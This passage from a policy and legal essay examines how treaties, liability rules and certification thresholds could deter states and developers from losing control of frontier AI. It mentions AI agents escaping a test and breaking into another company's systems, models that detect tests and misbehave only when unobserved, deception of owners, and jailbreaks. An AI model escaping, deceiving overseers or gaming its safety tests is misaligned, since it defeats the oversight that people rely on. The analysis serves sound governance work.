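Governments can also misjudge their rivals. Rendall and his co-authors find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although in September 2026 Donald Trump was proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins. They cite research that attributes the story of a race almost entirely to Americans, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened export controls on advanced chips to China.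 If they are right, the United States could accept extra risk to win a race that China has not entered, and China might then feel compelled to enter it.

### What governments and developers say they are risking

A government could take too little care without ever thinking about it. Some official statements, however, weigh the danger openly and choose speed.

The clearest example of a state accepting such a risk for the sake of speed comes from the US Department of War (2026). In a memo of 9 January on AI strategy, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told military leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. He described military AI as a race, asked for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and listed testing and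 certification among the "blockers" to remove. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that his department now treated such barriers as operational risks.

In the memo, Hegseth makes the comparison described in the care model, weighing the risks of delay against the danger from a misaligned system. The memo shows that a government can dislike an outcome, see that its own policy makes that outcome more likely, and proceed. It doesn't prove that the department takes too little care, because Hegseth could be right about which risk is greater. It also concerns the military use of existing models, where imperfect alignment will more often mean an unreliable tool than an AI that nobody can stop.

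According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the same administration's presidential memo on AI and national security also requires military systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes proof of this a term of the contract. This is consistent with the care model, in which a state takes some precautions and the dispute is about whether it takes enough.

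*'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that when Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control". In that sentence he named an outcome to avoid but did not say how much care to take. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

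Developers have been more explicit that the pace itself is a danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon supported him. But a company that slows down alone may lose its commercial lead, an objection Gan raises, citing Amodei himself. Executives who believe everyone should slow down, but who keep going because they expect their rivals to, are in much the same position as the teams in Armstrong's model.

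On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it has no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. In Gan's simulation, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. The exact gap depends on the scenario the simulation assumes.

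### If losing control would destroy the state

A critic can reply that h should be higher. If losing control of a very powerful AI system would destroy the state that built it, no lead over a rival could compensate, and a government would stop without a treaty once it had the information to understand this.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, support the first half of this reply. They observe that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would overpower any army in the world. A system that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control. On that assumption, h is enormous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

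The critic is also right that a ban does little to deter a government that underestimates the danger. Such a government does not expect to break the ban, so the penalty hardly worries it. In the example, the state that sees an added risk of 0.2 percent expects to gain 5 units from racing and lose 2. A fine would have to exceed 1,500 units to change its mind, which is more than it would lose from the disaster. Convincing it that the added risk is 2 percent would change its mind without any fine. An incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might do more to convince it than any clause.

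But a government also needs to know what its rivals are doing. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that everyone held back but will race if it expects the others to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state is better off racing whatever the others do. In a trust dilemma, a government can fully understand the danger and still race because it doesn't trust its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with a way to verify that states comply. Rivals are unlikely to let each other check without some such agreement, so the critic's demand for information is also an argument for a treaty, though a more demanding one than the nine-word ban.

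Roussel and colleagues show how narrow the critic's case is. Their model has two states that can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, and find four possible situations:

- If the cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
- At somewhat lower costs, both prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other.
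- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.
- If the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race, even if they admit that it will probably end in ruin.

The critic's reply is fully correct only in the first situation. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards that situation because experts and the public have become more worried, but found that the room for a pause was still limited in May 2026. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they may be inclined to see momentum. Their model also gives both states the same estimate of the risk, so it leaves out disagreement about how large the risk is.

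The last of these situations is possible even when survival is at stake, because a government may believe that losing the race would also destroy it. Rendall and his co-authors quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who compare this belief with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that such reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". This is a prediction, as no government has announced such a figure.

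The critic's reply also applies only to disasters that would destroy the state. An AI system that escaped and disrupted hospitals and banks in thirty countries might harm its home state about as much as any of the others, so the state would be back in the first row of the table. Companies also often decide how much care to take, and they can lose no more than they own.

Even in human extinction, a state's own loss (h) is smaller than the world's total loss (h + H). A country with a twentieth of the world's people counts only a twentieth of the loss if it considers only its own citizens. If its own loss is 1,000 units, the world's is 20,000. For a gain of 5 units, the country would accept an added risk of up to 0.5 percent, while the world as a whole should accept no more than 0.025 percent.

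## How international law holds states responsible for harm they did not intend

A government that counts only its own losses will take too little care to avoid harming others. International law can partly correct this, because a state that breaks an international obligation owes reparation to the states it injures, and it can usually break one without intending to.

### Breach without intent

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if its own action or failure to act breaches one of its obligations. The state's intentions matter only if the obligation refers to them. The Genocide Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a group, but most treaties do not refer to intent. A breach also does not require damage, unless the obligation is about damage. For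 example, a state that has promised to pass a law by a certain date breaches its obligation if it misses the date, even if no one is harmed.

In 1979, militants stormed the US embassy in Tehran, beginning the hostage crisis. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held Iran responsible for this first stage because the Iranian authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. The court did not find that Iran had sent the militants.

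A state that lost control of an AI system therefore could not use its lack of intent as a legal defence. The objector can accept this and still doubt that legal responsibility would make the state more careful. Whether it would depends on what the obligation requires, when a state breaches it and what consequences follow a breach.

A state's responsibility also depends on who was running the system. The conduct of armed forces counts as the state's own, so a state would answer directly for a military system that its soldiers could no longer stop. Companies run most frontier models, and a state does not automatically answer for what a company does, though it does answer for its own failure to regulate the company properly.

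### From smelter fumes to the climate

The duty to prevent cross-border harm goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Neither the company nor the Canadian government intended the damage. An arbitral tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, and ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal also limited how much sulphur the smelter could release, depending on the season and the weather, and ordered it to keep measurements, which meant an inspector could check compliance before any crops died.

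The ICJ stated a broader rule in its first contentious case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about the mines and warned nobody. The Court said every state has an obligation not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In 1949 it ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, but Britain received nothing until the 1990s.

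In 2010, the ICJ ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. It confirmed that the duty to prevent cross-border environmental damage is customary law, which binds states without any treaty. The duty is one of due diligence, which means a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment, but does not have to guarantee success.

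A year later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion applying this standard to states that sponsor companies to explore the deep seabed for minerals. Companies cannot explore there without a sponsor. According to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, the sponsor must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage and must act on "plausible indications" of risk even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. If it has done so, it owes nothing for damage the company still causes. The chamber suggested a trust fund to pay for damage that neither the sponsor nor the company has to cover.

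In frontier AI, too, private companies do the dangerous work while governments supervise them. If a court followed the seabed opinion, a government that had supervised a developer properly would owe nothing when the developer's model escaped, even if the developer went bankrupt.

In July 2025 the ICJ applied the duty of prevention to climate change, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. Three parts of its reasoning could matter for AI. The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. States must look for the scientific information they need to assess that risk. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care they must take.

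A lawyer could argue from the last point that loss of control calls for great care, because the possible harm is so large. But the Court set a stringent standard for the climate partly because the science is settled and a UN panel summarises it. There is no such agreement about loss of control over AI. Under the Court's reasoning, though, a government that cited the sceptics would also have to investigate whether they were right.

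### What the articles on hazardous activities require

The Commission adopted a second set of articles in 2001, on activities that are lawful but could cause significant harm across a border. Pemmaraju, who led that work, describes four main duties for the state where the activity takes place:

- It must require operators to obtain its permission before they start.
- Before it decides, it must have the risk assessed, including the risk to other countries.
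- If the assessment finds a risk of significant cross-border harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected and give them the relevant information.
- It must consult those states in good faith about how to prevent the harm.

If other states cannot agree with the state of origin, they can insist on an impartial inquiry into the facts, but the state of origin may still go ahead with the activity at its own risk.

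If these duties were applied to AI, a government would have to license any training run that might produce an uncontrollable model, obtain an assessment of the danger to people in other countries, share it with those countries' governments and consider their replies. It would have these duties whether or not it intended to lose control, and would have to carry out most of them before the model existed.

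One difficulty is that the General Assembly has only taken note of the articles and has never turned them into a treaty. Pemmaraju considers their main principles part of customary law because courts have endorsed them individually, but he was the articles' chief drafter and has an interest in thinking so.

The articles also cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". They would probably cover the harm if a model shut down a neighbouring state's power stations, but might not if it emptied bank accounts there. Pemmaraju cites the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who argues that similar duties should apply to cyberattacks because they too can damage infrastructure and endanger lives abroad.

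The third difficulty is that a state may not know the risks of what foreign companies do on its territory. While the Commission was working, developing countries objected to a proposal to presume that states know these risks. They had in mind the gas leak at Bhopal in India, at a plant that an American multinational controlled. A country that hosts a foreign developer's data centre could raise the same objection today.

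### When a state breaches a duty to prevent

The objector's strongest legal argument is that a state building an AI system it will be unable to control has not yet violated a ban on losing control. Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility provides that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event "when the event occurs". Preparing for the event is usually not a breach. Czechoslovakia built works to divert the Danube during a dispute with Hungary, and the ICJ held that the breach came when it diverted the river in October 1992, not when it built the works.

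The same logic holds even for genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. As Palassis (2017) describes, the ICJ found in 2007 that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its obligation to prevent it. Serbia was responsible for that violation, whether or not it shared the killers' intent, because it had influence over them, knew of the serious risk and did nothing.

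The Court added that failing to act breaches this duty only if genocide actually takes place, even though the duty begins as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

A ban on losing control would therefore work differently depending on the kind of duty it imposes. In the table, a careless state is one that skipped the risk assessment and other reasonable precautions.

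| What happens | Ban as an obligation of result | Ban as a duty to prevent, as in the genocide case | Separate duty to assess the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless state keeps control | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Careful state loses control | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Careless state loses control | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The nine-word ban looks like an obligation of result, but judges might read it as requiring only best efforts, as the International Law Commission observed that duties to prevent an event usually do. A state would then breach the ban only if it had been careless and had also lost control. This is the weakest form of obligation in the table, and it favors the objector.

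The breach would continue as long as the state was obliged to regain control and failed to do so. Canada's breach similarly lasted as long as the smelter's fumes crossed the border. A continuing breach gives a state a legal reason to keep trying to contain an escaped system, but no legal reason to avoid building it.

A state breaches a duty to assess a risk or notify its neighbours as soon as it fails to do so when required. In the Pulp Mills case, the ICJ held that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations under a treaty with Argentina by authorising the mills without first informing Argentina through their joint river commission. The Court found no unlawful pollution. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road beside a river without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had failed to prove that the road did any significant harm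 across the border.

A state may face few consequences for a procedural breach, however. Uruguay's mill was already operating, and the Court considered it a sufficient remedy to declare that Uruguay had acted wrongly. An embarrassing judgment some years later might do little to deter a government that stood to gain a lot from a race to develop AI. Procedural duties would be more effective if they slowed a project or gave rivals information in time to object.

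Some lawyers think a state can breach the duty of prevention itself before any harm occurs. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues this for solar radiation modification, proposed techniques for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. She describes three ways to read the duty. It could forbid any technology that is bound to cause cross-border harm, allow such a technology only with strong safeguards, or merely require states to limit and repair the side effects. She argues against the third reading because the duty would no longer be forward-looking.

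Her argument is stronger for technologies whose harm is foreseeable and irreversible, and many scientists describe uncontrolled AI that way. But she acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the duty's forward-looking part without material harm. The judgments against Uruguay and Costa Rica don't contradict this, because the Court treated their failures as breaches of separate procedural duties.

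She also argues that a few states cannot escape the duty by making a treaty among themselves, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on other states without their consent. If she is right, an agreement between the United States and China to accept a higher risk of losing control would not release either from its duties to other states.

### How far these duties cover AI

Lawyers who write about AI mostly argue from these older cases. In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) describe due diligence as a standard of behaviour found in a "patchwork" of separate obligations. The Corfu Channel rule and the rule against causing significant cross-border harm are general, while other obligations come from human rights law and the laws of war. Coco and Dias think these obligations may require states to carry out impact assessments, test systems, keep humans involved and regulate developers.

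The chapter, written in 2021, mainly discusses the dangers of biased algorithms, disinformation and unreliable weapons. An AI system that resists its operators goes beyond these dangers, but the chapter's reasoning should still apply to it, because a state's duty to protect others does not depend on who or what causes the harm.

Dias's later work on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, is more cautious. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, she writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. This duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. But she warns of a gap, because a state is usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

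The size of the gap depends on how precisely a state has to foresee the harm. The Court did not require Albania to know where each mine was. Nobody could have predicted exactly how OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but since then no government that hosts a frontier developer can credibly say that it could not foresee agents breaking out of a test.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not postpone protection against serious harm merely because scientists are uncertain. They also rely on the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that governments cannot wait for proof that AI threatens humanity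 before regulating it.

This argument deals well with low or unknown probabilities, but its weak point is the status of precaution. The paper calls precaution a general principle of international law while admitting that lawyers still debate its exact legal scope. It might be safer to rely on the seabed opinion, in which the chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence. Human rights treaties are also an awkward basis for duties to foreigners, because lawyers disagree about how far they protect people outside a state's territory.

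Governments disagree about whether there is a general duty of due diligence. According to Coco and Dias, Finland, France and the Netherlands have called it both a principle and an obligation in statements about digital technology. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, and the United Kingdom took a similar view about cyberspace. The American position matters most for AI because many of the leading developers are American. An American government could accept that it must not let a smelter poison Canadian farms and still deny any comparable duty about software.

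Even states that accept the duty may disagree about what it requires. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson 2023) lists factors that change the required level of care, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source and the severity of the possible harm. Governments that host frontier developers should face the highest standard on all of these. But a government cannot work out from these factors how many weeks to test a model or when to stop training one. During the Commission's work, according to Pemmaraju, some members wanted to make the duty as specific as possible and attach sanctions to it. Several states replied that the duty could be made specific only for particular activities.

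An injured state might also struggle to find a court that could hear its case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has not given one. Neither could be sued there over an AI accident unless it agreed or a treaty clause sent the dispute to the Court. Other states could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending some of their obligations to the responsible state, but few would want to do this to a superpower.

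*Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a group of eminent lawyers, proposes that any state may hold another responsible for failing to prevent environmental harm to the high seas, the deep seabed or the atmosphere outside national airspace. It counts "a low probability of disastrous impacts" as a risk that triggers the duty to prevent harm. These rules would suit loss of control well, but the resolution does not bind states and covers only the environment of those areas.

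### Paying without fault

Due diligence leaves victims without compensation when harm happens despite proper care. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would compensate them.

The Commission considered making states strictly liable for hazardous activities. Pemmaraju recounts that one of his predecessors, Julio Barboza, initially relied on this idea, but others objected that the activities were lawful. Barboza then proposed to make the operator strictly liable and the state liable only for its own lack of diligence. States are still strictly liable only where a treaty makes them so.

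The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 what strict liability can achieve that a rule about carelessness cannot. Suppose an AI developer is considering three training runs, worth 20, 15 and 10 units to it. Without precautions, each run would do 12 units of expected harm to other people. Precautions would cost 3 units per run and reduce that harm to 8, so they are worth taking.

If the developer is liable only for negligence, it takes the precautions and never has to pay for the remaining harm. If it is strictly liable, it also takes the precautions, because they save it 4 units in expected damages. The two rules lead to the same care but a different number of runs:

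| Run | Value to the developer | Net gain if liable only for negligence | Net gain if strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Third | 10 | 7 | −1 |

Under negligence, the developer carries out all three runs. Under strict liability, it stops after two. This is better for society because the third run is worth only 10 units but costs 11 in precautions and harm. Shavell shows more generally that both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability also makes them do less of an activity that remains dangerous when done carefully.

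Under a treaty that requires precautions, a state that met every standard of due diligence might still allow too many dangerous projects, or allow them too soon, because it would not pay for the harm that careful work still causes. Shavell's result assumes, however, that the victims can do little to protect themselves, that a court can identify and measure the harm, and that whoever caused it can pay.

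States accepted strict liability for one kind of accident in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it is liable regardless of fault. For damage in space, where other states have also chosen to take part in the activity, liability depends on fault. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Convention, so two rivals agreed on consequences for an outcome that neither intended, such as a satellite falling on a foreign country.

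States have seldom had to apply the 1972 Space Liability Convention. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite called Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6.04 million under the Convention and general principles of international law, and did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost, without admitting liability.

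Canada claimed mainly for the clean-up rather than for injured people or ruined property, and it is debatable whether the Convention covers clean-up costs. The settlement did not address the question. Still, a hostile power that had meant Canada no harm paid it within about three years of the accident, whereas Britain waited more than forty years for Albania to pay.

It is harder to say whether liability made the Soviet Union more careful. The Soviets launched no more of these satellites until 1980, and the new ones had a backup system that could eject the reactor's fuel to burn up high in the atmosphere. When another satellite, Cosmos 1402, failed in 1983, its fuel came down over the South Atlantic and apparently injured nobody. But C$3 million was trivial for a superpower's military programme, so embarrassment and diplomatic pressure probably mattered more than the bill.

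### Harm that nobody can pay for

Strict liability makes a state count harm to others only to the extent that it expects to pay for it. In the first row of the care model's table, the state would hold back if it had to pay for all 400 units of harm to others. If it expected to pay for only 100, its expected loss would be 4 and its gain 5, so it would still race.

Companies face a harder limit on liability than states do, because a bankrupt company pays nothing more. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A developer worth $10 billion has the same legal incentive to avoid a $10 billion disaster as a $10 trillion one. Insurance can raise the limit, but no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster either. A state can raise taxes to pay, but it can also refuse. After a large enough catastrophe, the state might no longer exist, and if everyone died, nobody could bring a claim.

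*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how other industries deal with harm that is too large for one company or country. Private insurers have begun to offer policies for small, measurable losses, such as those from chatbot errors. Private insurance may also cover damage from nuclear accidents up to a ceiling, above which the state often has to step in. Tran considers international funds that would pool such risks for AI, and asks why taxpayers should underwrite private companies whose products may not benefit the public in the way that vaccines do.

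A compensation fund would help the victims of a serious but survivable accident. It would do less to prevent accidents, because a developer that paid the same contribution however it behaved would gain nothing by being careful. To encourage care, the fund would have to charge developers more for riskier work, but Tran points out that nobody yet knows the probability or severity of many AI risks. Tran also doubts that countries in an arms race will cooperate on a fund, and does not propose a specific design.

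Another idea is to charge for near misses. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that American courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The extra payment would stand in for the damages that nobody could collect after a catastrophe, because there would be nobody left to pay or to sue.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion wants to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 million because it can pay at most $10 billion. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller incident of the same kind instead. If a court would make the developer pay $9.9 billion for that incident, its expected liability rises by $990 million to $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

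The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in 2023. He would multiply the damages once for each of eight warning signs that contributed to a harm, such as an AI system deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. A court would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, as it would under Weil's method. But Hanson's multiplier would be a guess, and if it were too low, developers would still take too little care.

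Both proposals work only if smaller incidents usually come before the disaster. If an AI system behaved well until it could escape for good, there might be no near miss to charge for. A heavy charge would also give developers a reason to hide incidents, so a state would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers to find out about them.

Applying the charge between states would require a new treaty, because international courts award compensation for injury and do not impose punitive damages. The treaty could require a state to pay a fixed sum if an AI system escapes its developer's control, even if the system does no damage. Unlike the nine-word ban alone, this would make a state pay for a loss of control that it survives, without anyone having to prove intent, carelessness or harm. States would then have to weigh a faster release against the risk of paying, though a rich state might accept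 the charge to stay ahead.

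## Requiring precautions and proof of safety

A charge of losing control over an AI can be brought only after control is lost. Supporters of red lines can instead seek duties that apply earlier and aim to prevent the forbidden outcome. Governments already regulate aircraft this way, forbidding airlines to carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified its design.

### Redrafting the nine-word clause

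To turn an outcome into a duty, drafters have to settle five things:

1. the outcome they want to avoid
2. a risk threshold for that outcome
3. the evidence that a system stays below the threshold
4. who judges the evidence
5. what happens if it falls short

The nine-word ban settles only the first of these. A version that settles all five might read:

> No Party shall train, test or release a frontier AI system, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so, until an independent body has found, on evidence from the developer, that the chance of losing control of the system at that stage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Each Party shall stop any system that lacks this finding.

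Before training, the evidence might come from smaller models and from the security of the developer's computers. Before release, it would include tests of the finished system.

A government would breach the clause by licensing a system without this finding, even if the system never caused any trouble. The clause therefore meets the objector's condition that a rule must change something the state chooses to do, because governments choose what to license. It also takes the estimate of risk away from the party that wants to go ahead. In the earlier example, a state raced because it put the added risk at 0.2 percent when the true figure was 2 percent. Under this clause, the same mistake would make no difference, because both figures are far above 0.01 percent.

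Segerie gave 1 in 10,000 per year as an example in his exchange with Habryka. If loss of control killed everyone, that risk would amount to about 830,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports that Russell suggested a much lower figure for superintelligent systems, about 1 in 100 million per year, whereas he said some AI executives estimate the risk at 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. Russell's figure would amount to some 80 expected deaths a year on the same assumption. A treaty that also counted brief, recoverable escapes as loss of control could tolerate a higher number, so drafters need to define the outcome before they choose a threshold.

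They also have to decide what the threshold applies to. The redrafted clause limits the risk from each system, so if a hundred systems each posed a 1 in 10,000 risk a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in that year could be about 1 in 100.

### Who has to prove what

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to American senators in December, Russell argued that developers should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. He admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. As a minimum, he wanted proof that a system would not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. Any system that did so would have to be shut down and taken off the market, a penalty he had already proposed in July in *Stuart Russell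 Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). For openly released models, this would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and carry code that let a regulator switch it off.

His main reason for putting the burden on developers is that nobody understands how large language models work inside. Engineers can usually predict how a design change will affect an aircraft, but a developer trains a model through vast numbers of small adjustments and then has to find out what it has made. If regulators had to prove danger before acting, developers would benefit from this ignorance.

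Russell also told the senators that states should be able to agree on rules, because every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control. Even with that shared interest, they would have to agree on what developers must prove.

He used the argument again in September 2026, against Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development. InternetUA reports that Amodei had compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. Russell replied that a new aircraft may enter service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He found some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models above a certain level of capability should have to be certified.

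The obvious objection is that developers may be unable to meet the requirement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within red lines. It adds that a better analysis might show that they won't, because models learn by imitating people, and people try to preserve themselves. The post still defends the requirement, arguing that the right level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. Likewise, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant must meet the safety standard even if it doesn't yet know how.

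A critic could fairly call the redrafted clause a ban on frontier AI until the science improves. With a strict enough threshold, it would in effect limit development. That may be a good reason to oppose the clause, but it contradicts the complaint that such a rule changes nothing.

### What reactors and aircraft must show

The comparison with nuclear power has become common. Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI asked in October 2026 for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch repeats Russell's example that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown.

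The official American target is less strict. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the other risks of death faced by people living nearby. For practical use, its staff translated this into a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a chance of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000. Designers of some newer reactors calculate core-damage risks below 1 in a million.

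Engineers have to calculate how likely a reactor accident is, because nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to find out. They list the events that could start an accident and the safety systems that would have to fail for it to continue, estimate the probability of each from experience with pumps, valves and people, and combine the estimates. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in a given year is one in a million. But if whatever breaks the pipe also disables the cooling one time in ten, the chance is one in 10,000.

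The Commission published the first large study of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers later found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. With Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, that makes five such accidents at commercial power plants in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl's design had flaws that Western reactors lacked, but it suggests that regulators should leave a wide margin between a calculated risk and the threshold.

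American and European regulators require that any catastrophic failure in an airliner have a probability below about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They based this limit on past accidents. Airliners had had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these. The regulators assumed that a new aircraft might have a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they divided the resulting 1 in 10 million by a hundred. They also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

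Manufacturers show that they meet the target by testing parts separately and calculating how failures could combine, as in the nuclear industry. For software, regulators require a disciplined development process instead of a calculated failure probability, and documents must trace every requirement through to the code and the tests. Frontier AI would be harder to certify even by that standard, because no engineer wrote the rules that a trained model follows.

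### How many tests it would take

A developer without a trusted calculation of this kind could try to prove safety by testing alone. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with a failure rate of p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

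> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
>
> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure, or about 30,000 by the rule of thumb 3/p. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all to make the same claim.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 per trial | About 300 |
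| Below 1 in 10,000 per trial | About 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million per trial | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The burden of proof matters most when there are too few trials to settle the question. Suppose the threshold is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure. Its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but could still be several times higher than the threshold. A developer that has to prove safety must therefore keep testing, whereas it may release the model if the regulator has to prove danger.

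An AI developer can run 30,000 automated trials far more easily than an aircraft maker can complete 340,000 years of flying. But the redrafted clause limits the risk per year, not per trial. For a system that performs a million tasks a year in which it could escape, the chance of escape per task must be below about 1 in 10 billion to meet the annual threshold. Showing this would take 30 billion trials without an escape.

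### Why AI tests prove less than they seem to

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the situations the system will encounter in use, but AI tests fall short of both conditions.

Trials are not independent when many of them are variations on the same situation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* used 400 simulated test cases, with 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. The versions differed only in surface details such as the context of the task. If the cases were independent and a model passed all 400, its failure rate would probably be below 0.75 percent. If the versions of a scenario always came out the same way, passing all 400 would be equivalent to passing only 20 independent trials, and the model's failure rate could be as high as 14 percent.

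Tests also differ from real use because models may detect them. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test could pass any number of trials. The scientists in Beijing had this problem in mind when they proposed a red line against systems that can mislead their regulators. The post on the OECD's site also points out that users hunt for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so a failure that is extremely rare among ordinary prompts may become common once somebody finds the right one and shares it.

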